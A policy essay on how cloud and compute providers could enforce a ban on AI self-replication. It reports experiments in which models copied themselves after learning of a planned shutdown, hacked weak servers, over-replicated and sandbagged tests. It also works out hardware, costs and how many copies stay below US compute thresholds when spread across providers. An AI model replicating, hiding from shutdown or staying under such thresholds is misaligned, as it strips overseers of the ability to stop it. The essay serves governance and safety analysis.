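# Enforcing a Ban on AI Self-Replication Through Cloud and Compute Providers

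## What would a ban on AI self-replication forbid, and where could it be enforced?

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without a human approving it. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have proposed that states forbid it, usually as part of a short list of "red lines", which are things that no AI system may do, or that nobody may use an AI system for, whatever the benefit. They worry about how to shut such a system down. An operator can shut down a program that runs on one machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the program spreads by itself, someone has to disable every copy.

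### Two kinds of copy

An AI agent has two parts: a model and a much smaller, ordinary program. The model's learned numbers, called weights, are stored in a large file, and anyone who has that file can run the model. The program sends the model instructions and stored notes, then carries out the commands the model returns. An agent might copy both parts or only the program, and the two cases require quite different amounts of hardware.

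A full copy includes the weights, so it needs enough AI chips to run them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risk testing, reserves the term self-replication for a complete working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment. A language model cannot normally read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains, but an agent with access to the file system could copy the weights file like any other file and start a second instance.

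Air and colleagues at Palisade Research staged such a case. They instructed agents to break into a deliberately weak server and install the weights, the software that runs them and the agent program on it. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and run), succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts on a single data-centre chip, not counting 11 runs in which it refused. In a longer trial, the same model started on a machine in Canada with one prompt and no further human input. Within 2 hours 41 minutes, it had produced a chain of working copies in the United States, Finland and India.

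The servers had no defensive layers, and the researchers told the agents which machines to attack, a limit that The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* also stresses. A human had also asked for the copying, so the experiment tested whether a model can replicate, not whether it would try unprompted. The Decoder leads with a higher success rate, 81 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but that figure comes from a different task, in which Claude installed Qwen's weights because it had no access to its own.

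An agent-only copy leaves the weights where they are. The agent puts its program and stored memory on a second server, and the copy there sends its requests to a model that another company hosts. This requires only an ordinary server and paid access to the model. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent that has accumulated enough money could, in principle, buy another server, for instance from a cloud service, and deploy its own program on it.

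The best-known claim of a real case dates from February 2026. According to MEXC's *Cause for Concern* (2026), an article that the cryptocurrency exchange reposted, an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw rented a server, set up a "child" agent there and bought the child its own model access, paying with bitcoin from its own wallet. The article also says that no human knew, which is hard to reconcile with the account of Alby (2026), the bitcoin-wallet company behind the story, which calls the episode an "experiment". Alby also has a product to promote, and the child was a helper with its own task, so it may not have been a close copy of the parent. The individual steps are still believable, because programs routinely rent servers and install software on them.

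### What the proposals say

The earlier of the two main texts is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It came out of the March 2024 meeting in Beijing and lists five red lines. The first rules out any system that is "able to copy or improve itself" unless a person explicitly approves the step and helps with it. This covers both exact copies and new AI systems with similar or greater abilities. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials at the meeting. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials were enthusiastic, though this did not amount to adopting the proposal.

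"Able to" makes this a ban on a capability, whether or not a system ever uses it. Read literally, it would seem to cover the Qwen models that Palisade tested, which members of the public already have on their computers. A ban on the act would be narrower, and the World Economic Forum (2025) words its example that way, as "engaging in unauthorized self-replication". The difference decides who could enforce the rule, because somebody has to test a model to establish a capability, and a company that rents out computers can at best notice an act.

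The clause also leaves open what counts as approval. Businesses routinely let software start more copies of a service when demand rises. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tests for self-replication in this kind of work, either by giving agents the job of balancing load across servers or by having an automatic process repeatedly scale down the agents' services. An operator who gives an agent the job of balancing load has approved some actions, though perhaps not copying the agent itself. Agent-only copies probably fall under the Beijing clause, since the second agent is a new system of similar ability, but they fall outside any definition that requires the weights to move. A treaty would have to settle what counts as approval and whether agent-only copies are covered before anyone could comply with it.

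The second text, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, is broader. It asks governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and has the backing of more than 300 prominent figures. The call itself does not mention replication, but the campaign's answers to common questions include, as one of several example red lines, a ban on developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers endorse no specific line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

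Later workshops have not gone much further. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists loss of control among seven areas where participants saw a need for red lines, but notes that they did not all agree on the specific lines it records. The replication clauses are therefore proposals, and neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call binds a state or a company.

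### What has come of the request

The Global Call's organisers had outlined steps towards a treaty. States would endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would define them more closely. By December, a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement would open the way to treaty negotiations.

The summit in India produced a declaration backed by 88 countries, including the United States and China. Capital's *Inteligența artificială, reglementată mai strict* (2026) attributes the agreement to a clause making the declaration's guidelines voluntary. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for worldwide controls on AI. The next session is in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

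Twenty-two political leaders endorsed a call on September 21 for control of frontier AI (the most advanced models), with mandatory testing and a possible new UN institution to set standards and enable verification. The statement is not binding and specifies no technical thresholds, and neither the United States nor China had signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council a day later, the American representative opposed a global regulator, while China's ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet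 Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Talks on autonomous weapons, another candidate for a red line, give a rough idea of how quickly states might agree on a ban. States have discussed these weapons at the UN for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) points to the forum's consensus procedure, which lets any one country block a deal. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a replication ban need not go through that forum and threatens no existing arsenal, but the same large powers would still have to agree to it.

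Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks in general within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. That deadline would fall in late 2027, after he has left office. With about five weeks of 2026 left, the agreement that the Global Call wanted by December looked out of reach.

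### Renting a computer and running a model

Many organisations that use AI rent computers from a compute provider, either a large general cloud or a "neocloud", a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. They usually rent infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies servers, storage and network connections and the customer chooses the software. A customer opens an account, registers a means of payment and picks a type of server and a location. Within minutes the provider assigns a machine, or more often an isolated share of one, and the customer logs in remotely and starts a workload, which is the program or set of programs to be run. The provider charges by the hour or the second until somebody switches the server off. Providers also offer an interface through which a program can take most of these steps as easily as a person. The provider has the account details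 and payment records, and can measure how hard the machines are working and how much data goes in and out. It does not ordinarily read what is in a customer's files or memory, and customers with trade secrets or medical records would object if it did.

AI companies use such machines both to train models and to run them. Training produces the model's weights. The developer runs huge amounts of data or practice tasks through the model and adjusts these numbers a little each time. For a leading model, this occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the model, which engineers call inference, doesn't change the weights. The operator loads them into the chips' memory, and the model answers requests while the machine is on. Each open-weight model in the Palisade test needed only one or two chips to run. A replica only has to run, so a rule that covers only training would miss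 the copying itself.

### Where a rule could apply

A ban could be enforced at five points between the first training run and a working replica, and different parties hold the information at each point.

| Point | What a rule could require there | Who holds the relevant information |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Registering large runs; not training a model to copy itself | The developer, which chooses the data and the tasks; a provider that rents it the chips knows mainly the size of the run |
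| Testing before release | Evidence that the model cannot or will not replicate | The developer, and any outside evaluators it lets in |
| Custody of the weights | Secure storage and a record of every transfer | The developer, for as long as it keeps the weights to itself |
| Renting of computers | Checking customers, watching accounts, stopping workloads | The compute provider; for an agent-only copy, also the company that hosts the model |
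| Sale of chips | Licences and records of buyers | Chipmakers, dealers and export authorities |

The Beijing statement relies on the first two points. It calls for governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and for developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Leading companies have meanwhile relaxed their own rules on replication. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards in its safety policy, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release. A testing rule would have to reverse these changes and would depend on developers for most of its evidence.

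Custody of the weights is a strong control only for models that stay on their developer's servers. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent found that the weights were publicly available on Hugging Face, the model library, and downloaded them from there instead of transferring them from its own machine. Chip sales have a different weakness, because the seller knows who bought the hardware but can infer little from that about what will be running on it three years later.

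Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call gives a role to compute providers, the companies that rent out computers. The campaign outlines enforcement through a treaty, national regulators that license and audit AI systems, and an international verification body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. But unlike everyone else in the table, a provider is operating the machine when a copy starts up on it, and can turn the machine off. How much the provider would notice depends on the kind of copy. A full copy occupies AI chips, which are expensive and comparatively few. An agent-only copy looks like any other small customer's server, but it also depends on the company that hosts its model, which receives every request and can close the account. Neither company can shut down a copy on self-hosted compute, meaning computers that their owner runs for its own use, if the weights are there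 too.

The strategy relies on compute providers, who would check who their customers are, control accounts, watch for suspicious unattended workloads (those that keep running, and perhaps spending money, with no person directing them) and cut them off. It does not try to police the intent behind training, because training an AI to replicate looks much like training it for ordinary work.

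## Is it right to give up policing training?

The argument for leaving training alone and relying on compute providers has five steps:

1. An AI system that copies itself uses ordinary skills, such as writing code and administering servers.
2. A developer's intention to teach copying therefore doesn't show in the training data, in the amount of computing or in most of the training tasks.
3. Every running copy needs a computer.
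4. Much of the suitable computing belongs to companies that rent it out, and these companies can identify their customers and cut them off.
5. Enforcement therefore belongs with those companies.

The evidence for the premises is fairly good, but the premises don't fully support the conclusion. A regulator who cannot tell what a developer intended can still test the finished model and require the developer to guard the weights.

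### Does copying take special skills?

Some general-purpose models can copy themselves without special training. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two open-weight models from that year, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They gave each model a program through which it could type commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself on the same device, and left it alone. A run succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama managed this in 5 of 10 runs and Qwen in 9 of 10. The failures were beginner's mistakes in server administration. In one run, an agent shut down its own model while trying to clear a suspected conflict between programs.

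A copy on the same device is about the easiest to make, because all the files are already there. In the team's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models and required the copy to run in a separate container, an isolated share of a server that behaves like its own machine. The agent had to log in, transfer its program and weights, work out which software was missing, and start everything up. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten runs, and the best two succeeded seven times each. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times.

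More capable models tended to succeed more often. The correlation between a model's success rate and its score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.694, and no model with an average score below about 39 succeeded. We would expect this if the ability to self-copy came with general competence, although models from the same family are hardly independent data points. The set-up also made copying easier, because both containers were on one physical server, the researchers put the login details in the instructions, and nobody was defending the target. The study therefore measured whether a model can install itself on a machine that somebody has already provided.

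In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory put agents in charge of an online service and asked them to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds while demand rose and fell. The researchers never asked for copies, but all 13 model configurations in the main results started extra copies of themselves in at least 7 of 10 runs. An agent needed only one standard command to do this, and the cluster's management software handled the remaining steps.

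The same laboratory made the task harder in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026. An automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent's only instruction was to keep the service available. Of 21 model variants, 14 launched a new copy in at least half of their runs. Lasting success required a separate deployment that the process couldn't reach, and only seven variants created one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 7 of 10 runs. Several of the others kept adding copies to the group that the process was shrinking. The models in this experiment are older than those in the rest of the report, so newer ones would probably do better. But the agents already had control of the cluster and a manual for it, which an intruder would not have.

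The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked the separate skills over a longer period. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench, a set of tasks that covers obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in sequence without detection. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running.

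A chain of steps is harder to complete than any one of them. *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a study in which an agent found security flaws about 80 per cent of the time, exploited them about 53 per cent of the time and then copied itself in 88 per cent of cases. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37 per cent for the whole attack. Copying had the highest success rate of the three steps, though the researchers had supplied ready-made tools for it.

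Abilities of this kind have also improved quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent in the Palisade experiment, whereas Opus 4 had managed around 5 per cent in May 2025, according to The Decoder. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already expected in an early report that further training could produce much more competent agents, even if the training wasn't aimed at replication.

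One objection is that these tests all leave out the hardest part, surviving in the open for weeks while people try to remove the copy. Survival might well take special training, and training a model to hide from administrators has fewer innocent explanations than training it to install software. AISI's results give this objection some support, since staying on a machine was among the weakest skills. But companies also train models for security testing, which includes avoiding detection. The premise is well supported for copying but less so for survival.

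### What would show up in a training run?

A developer who wanted to teach a model to copy itself would use server software manuals, cloud companies' documentation and a lot of code, all of which are already in ordinary training data. In a typical practice task, an agent might install a model on an empty server and earn a point when the server answers a question. This is useful practice for an engineering assistant, and it covers most of what the second Fudan study tested. The instruction in the Shanghai laboratory's experiment, to keep a service available, could be used unchanged in a training set on running websites.

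The amount of computing is even less informative, because it depends on the size of the model and the quantity of data, not on what the data is about. Model size is also a poor guide to the result. In Palisade Research's trials, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, a lower rate than the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B achieved.

A developer may also never have intended its model to replicate. In one part of their second study, Pan and colleagues gave agents an unrelated task and let them discover that somebody planned to shut them down. Some agents copied themselves, though nobody had told them to. The researchers had built this scenario to see whether that would happen, and AISI has found no evidence so far of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Still, a model might copy itself because that helps with some other goal, and a rule about the developer's purpose would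 not cover that case.

The more promising objection is that training can affect how a model behaves even where it leaves no trace in the data. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every run of the response-time test, but only Qwen made more copies than the job needed, which it did in all ten runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the success rate "a poor proxy for actual risk". Developers can also train a model to decline. Neither model in the first Fudan study refused the instruction to replicate, but the newer Qwen model in Palisade's trials sometimes did.

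But this behaviour is not very stable. When Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use more of the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself and OpenAI's o4-mini went from copying itself in 90 per cent of runs to 20 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every run. A good result in one scenario is therefore weak evidence about the next. A finished model's behaviour also can't show what its developer wanted, since careless and deliberate training could produce the same excess of copies. So the objection supports testing models, but testing doesn't make developers' intentions easier to police.

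### Does every copy end up with a provider?

A running copy needs a computer, almost by definition. A weights file can sit unused on a disk, but it does nothing until somebody or something loads it onto chips. An agent-only copy also depends on the computer that runs its model, which is why the Fudan researchers chose open-weight models. If they had used a model on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could have stopped both the original and the copy by switching that model off.

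It is less certain that the computer will belong to a company that knows its customers. An early AISI result was encouraging, since five leading models could start servers at cloud providers but struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a company verifies who a customer is. These checks may now be less of an obstacle. By the third quarter of 2025, obtaining computing and money were the stages at which the best models did well. AISI uses simulated versions of payment companies and cloud providers where it can, so neither result is strong evidence of how a real compliance department would fare.

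An AI system can also break into servers instead of renting them. Palisade's agents hacked servers that, within the experiment, belonged to somebody else. If a hacked server is in a provider's data centre, the provider can still disconnect it, but its identity check will have identified only the victim. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes experts who worry more about criminals using such agents than about AI going out of control on its own. If they are right, there is usually a person to look for, though that person may not have opened an account under their own name.

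In October 2026, Anthropic suggested that copies might not need data centres. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes experiments with poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps needed to replicate but struggled with the full sequence. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests that the researchers had simplified by removing some of the security steps. Anthropic estimated that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

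Critics replied that the experiments were too simplified and didn't show self-replication, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). They also said the controlling model ran on another machine. If so, that machine's operator could have ended the experiment by switching it off, much as with an agent-only copy. In another of the experiments, though, a small model did run across 15 TV boxes. Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly. For now, the findings suggest where provider controls will stop working, and perhaps how soon, but they don't show that the controls are useless for the larger models that still need data-centre chips.

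### From "able to" to "does"

The Beijing statement would ban the ability to self-replicate, but a provider can at best notice an act, such as a customer's server starting another server and sending it a large file. Relying on providers alone therefore narrows the ban to a rule that no system may copy itself without approval.

A ban on the act of self-replication is much narrower than a ban on the ability. In the second Fudan study, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and ten others replicated themselves. Read literally, a ban on the ability would make all eleven illegal, including the Qwen model, which Alibaba published in September 2024, and nobody can recall the files. A ban on the act would leave the Qwen file lawful on any computer until it starts a copy that no human has approved.

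The best argument for the narrower rule, which bans the act of self-replication but not the ability, is that companies can obey it without giving up their products. Competent coding agents can install software on servers, and a model is software, so a ban on the ability would by now cover most of the agents that businesses want to buy. Governments would either ignore such a ban or fill it with exceptions.

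Banning the act of self-replication rather than the ability also shifts responsibility from the developer to the person who runs the agent. A developer violates a ban on the ability when training ends, and a test can prove it. A violation of a ban on the act may happen years later and in another country, and the proof is in a provider's logs. A developer who sells a model that copies itself with very little prompting may not have broken the ban, unless a separate rule makes the developer liable for what its customers' agents do.

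Enforcing a ban on the act still requires distinguishing approved copies from the rest. In the Shanghai experiments' response-time test, Qwen2.5-72B made 66 copies over ten runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 for the same job. Zhang and colleagues could call the difference excessive because they had designed the task and knew how many copies it required. A provider doesn't know that about its customers' work, but the customer could state a maximum in advance. Any copies above it would count as unapproved, whatever the agent's reasons.

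### What the concession gives away

The first loss from giving up policing training is early warning. AISI's testers set the tasks themselves, so they could measure how much models' ability to self-replicate rose between early 2023 and summer 2025 without a single real case. A provider that looks only for acts of self-replication would have missed this rise. Its first sign of trouble would be a copy that is already running, and more might quickly follow. Live in the Future reports that in a simulator published by Palisade, Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours. Palisade stresses that this is an upper bound, not a forecast, but even a far lower rate would leave a provider little time to investigate a customer.

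The second loss concerns weights that have left their developer's control. A developer can withhold, retrain or delete a model only before its weights are published or stolen. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring around it, and that nobody can patch weaknesses in weights that the defender no longer hosts. A thief who runs stolen weights on his own chips doesn't need a provider. Rules on training and release wouldn't recover those weights either. Such rules help only before the weights get out, and the provider strategy leaves that period unguarded.

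This period may be short. AISI estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If testers find a worrying ability in a leading closed model, a model that anyone can download may have it less than a year later. A few months would be enough to alert providers and fix the most obvious weaknesses, but hardly enough for governments to negotiate anything.

### Testing without judging intent

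A middle position avoids most of this loss by dropping the question of why a developer chose its data and tasks, while keeping two duties that don't depend on the answer. The developer must have each advanced model tested for replication before release and protect the weights against theft. The first premises of the argument don't count against either duty. If copying comes with general competence, that is a reason to test every highly capable model, including those whose developers never thought about replication.

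It is hard to decide what a test result should lead to. RepliBench tests the components of replication separately. According to AISI, a model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to replicate from start to finish. The tests are therefore better at ruling replication out than at confirming it. A threshold that only required a model to copy itself onto an unguarded machine would also be useless by now, since models from 2024 could do that. A sensible threshold would require a model to copy itself despite realistic defences and real obstacles to obtaining money and machines.

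Results also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported minimal replication risk for models stronger than those tested at Fudan. Pan and colleagues think the companies' tests probably failed to bring out what the models could do. They could not establish why, because the companies had disclosed too little about their tasks and the programs connecting the models to the computer. Some tasks clearly differed. OpenAI's test involved a bitcoin wallet, for example, whereas the Fudan agents received their login with the instructions. A regulator would have to prescribe both the program and the tasks, or developers could choose the combination that suits them.

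A developer could also cheat by making its model underperform. AISI has confirmed that models can underperform when asked to, and that this is harder to detect from their output on harder tasks. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for models underperforming unprompted and detected no cases. The greater danger is probably a company that wants a low score, so the tests need outside examiners with enough access to try the model in several ways.

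The sharpest disagreement will be over open-weight models. A developer can't guard a model's weights and also publish them, so above the threshold the duty to guard them becomes a ban on publication. That would seriously hurt researchers and smaller companies, and it would achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing equivalent models. A government that isn't prepared to restrict open release can still require the tests, so that it knows roughly when to expect trouble even though it couldn't prevent it.

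Even with that gap, the middle position seems clearly better than policing nothing before a copy runs. It costs more than the provider strategy alone, but most of the cost falls on a few developers of advanced models, who already run many such tests.

### When replication is the stated goal

A developer's intent is sometimes visible, although the argument so far has assumed that it is hidden. For example, a developer might write a practice task in which the agent scores a point for every copy it gets running on a machine that nobody has authorised it to use. The purpose is then clear from the scoring code, so an auditor who reads the code, or an employee who hands it over, doesn't have to infer the intent from the size of the run or the subject of the data. This case is consistent with the argument for the concession, which covers only *most* training tasks.

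A ban that covers only the act of self-replication might well permit training a model to do it. The copies would run in a closed test environment on machines the developer had set up for the purpose, and the developer would have approved each copy. Nothing unlawful would happen until somebody released the model and it copied itself elsewhere. An employee who reported the project would be disclosing a trade secret without reporting any offence.

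A treaty could ban replication training without requiring states to monitor training runs for it. States would punish it when evidence came to light. Bribery laws already work this way. A bribe to a consultant can look like any other fee, and no authority tries to check the purpose of every payment, but bribery is still a crime, and prosecutors act when an insider or a document reveals it.

A determined developer could get round this by deleting the explicit score and training on ordinary deployment tasks until the model was just as capable. The offence would then cover only developers who were careless or saw no need to hide. That is a real weakness, but the rule would place little burden on honest developers, who have little use for a task that rewards unauthorised copying. Developers who disguise the goal would also have to train for it less directly, which is probably less efficient.

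The offence should require that the score rewards copying *without approval*. A ban on rewarding any copying would also cover legitimate work such as the Shanghai laboratory's load-balancing job, which would reward an agent for starting copies of itself if it were used as a training task. Safety researchers may also want to train a small model to replicate in order to study how it behaves and how to stop it. An exemption could cover them if they notify a regulator beforehand and keep the model isolated, which would exclude secret projects.

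## How much computing does a copy need, and would existing thresholds notice it?

A compute provider that can't look closely at every customer needs a way to pick out the few that matter. Governments have so far mostly done this by setting a threshold of computing power and applying extra rules only to customers or models above it. This method works poorly for replicas because a full copy of a very large model fits on one rented server, which is about 1 per cent of the threshold in the newest US rule, and an agent-only copy needs no AI chips at all.

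### Fitting the weights into memory

Memory is the main constraint on running a model, since the size of the weights sets the minimum amount of hardware. That size is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits that store each one. Developers often train with 16 bits per parameter, but a model can run on weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, usually with a modest loss of quality.

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes (GB) when each parameter is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, has 80 GB of memory. The standard server holds eight H100s, giving it 640 GB, which is enough to hold the weights.

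| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Eight-chip H100 servers needed | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 GB | 1 | 140 GB |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 2 | 280 GB |
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 4 | 560 GB |

The model needs some of the leftover memory for intermediate results, which grow with the length of the text it is working on and the number of conversations it handles at once. The 500 GB figure is also slightly low, because developers often keep parts of a model at higher precision. One server is therefore enough for the 4-bit version, with little memory to spare.

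A commercial test gives a rough check on these figures. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* reports that a call-centre consultancy ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a current open-weight model, on four rented H200 chips with 141 GB of memory each, or 564 GB in total. The consultancy needed five tries to get the model running stably, with 10 to 15 minutes of loading each time, and then used it for 48 to 64 agents. The test shows that half a server of the newer type can run a model good enough for a business to consider, though it doesn't settle what a trillion-parameter model needs.

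Many copies would need less. The open-weight models in the Palisade experiment ran on one or two chips. A stolen copy of a leading closed model might need more, though developers rarely publish how large those models are. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with ten trillion parameters would take up 5,000 GB of memory and need nine H100 servers.

Transferring the weights takes little time compared with the rest of the job. Sending 500 GB takes about seven minutes at 10 gigabits per second and a little more than an hour at 1 gigabit per second.

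### What the server costs

An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, or $23.60 for a server with eight of them, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Other measures are fairly close. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October completed rentals at neoclouds averaged $2.74 per chip and the median advertised price was $3.53, or $21.92 and $28.24 for the server. The largest clouds charge more. Holori, a price-comparison service, listed Amazon's eight-H100 server at $55.04 an hour in April in *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* (2026).

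At the November price, running one full copy of the trillion-parameter model would cost about $570 a day, or $207,000 a year. The cost is a serious obstacle for an agent that has to earn its own money, but it is trivial for a criminal group or a company whose agent spends from the company account, and an agent that breaks into a server pays nothing.

Finding an available machine may be harder than paying for one. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of AI chip in early 2026, and prices have risen since. The shortage probably limits full copies more than any legal threshold currently does, but it could end as new data centres open.

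### One server against the legal thresholds

The newest threshold comes from a US export rule of November 2026. It requires a licence when a data centre abroad provides more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working with. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 gives 15,832 TPP, the figure in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

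At 15,832 TPP per chip, a customer crosses the 12,000,000 TPP threshold with the 758th chip. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch separately arrived at about 750. One eight-chip server has 126,656 TPP, or 1.06 per cent of the threshold, so a customer crosses it with the ninety-fifth server.

An older type of threshold counts the operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set it at 10^26 operations. A US export control on model weights from January 2025 used the same figure, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). An eight-H100 server at full speed performs 7.9 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second. In a year it could perform about 2.5 × 10^23, one four-hundredth of the threshold. The chips work twice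 as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the fraction is then one two-hundredth.

Even this comparison overstates how close a copy comes to the threshold. A server that runs a model spends much of its time moving weights out of memory, so it performs far fewer operations than its peak speed would allow. More importantly, the threshold applied only to training, so an operator could run a finished model on a thousand servers for ten years without adding to the total that the order covered.

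| Threshold | What counts towards it | Share that one eight-H100 server uses | One-server copies that stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP (US rule, November 2026) | Capacity for companies from the listed countries, at one data centre or several linked ones | 1.06% | 94 |
| 26,900,000 TPP (US rule, January 2025, never enforced) | Chips shipped to one recipient in a year | 0.47% | 212 |
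| 10^26 operations (US order of 2023, revoked) | Training one model | 0.25% for a year at full speed, if running counted | No limit, since running a model is not training |

The middle row, an allowance for small orders that needed no licence, comes from Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

These thresholds are high because they were set for other purposes. The November rule is meant to "prevent certain foreign actors from leveraging advanced computing power", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The 2023 order targeted developers of the most advanced models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case for giving compute providers a role in AI regulation, also focuses on customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. This focus is meant to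 limit the burden to a few large companies.

The November threshold matches that focus quite well. Ninety-four H100 servers stay below it and cost about $19 million a year at the November price. Four of Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks also stay below it and would cost about $27 million a year at the reserved rate of $761.90 an hour each, listed in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". That is fair for a rule about large foreign customers, but the threshold is very high for a rule about replicas, because a single copy costs about a hundredth as much.

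### How many copies fit below the threshold

The figure of 94 copies depends on the size of the model. If each copy needs two servers, 47 fit below the November threshold, and if each needs nine, as the ten-trillion-parameter model would, ten fit. If a copy runs on a single H100, 757 fit. No plausible model is large enough for a single copy to cross the threshold.

TPP is also the wrong unit for this purpose because it measures calculating speed, and a copy mostly needs memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but three-quarters more memory, so a model like the one in the consultancy's test fits on four H200s, and 189 copies stay below the threshold. As chips gain memory faster than speed, more copies fit below the threshold without any change in the law.

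Each copy can also serve many agents. The consultancy ran at least 48 agents on its four chips, and 189 sets of four chips would support about 9,000 at the same load. The consultancy's agents only read and reviewed files, so the same chips might support fewer agents doing heavier work, but a regulator who counts servers will still greatly underestimate how many agents are active.

Spreading the copies over several providers raises the limit again. Under the November rule, capacity at different sites counts together if the data centres are "linked". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains this as sharing resources and balancing workloads as a unified whole. Competing providers don't normally do that, and their data centres probably wouldn't count as linked just because the copies exchanged messages over the internet. Each provider would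 then have its own allowance of 94 one-server copies. The October price survey found 34 providers offering H100s, enough for 3,196 copies if the providers had that many machines free.

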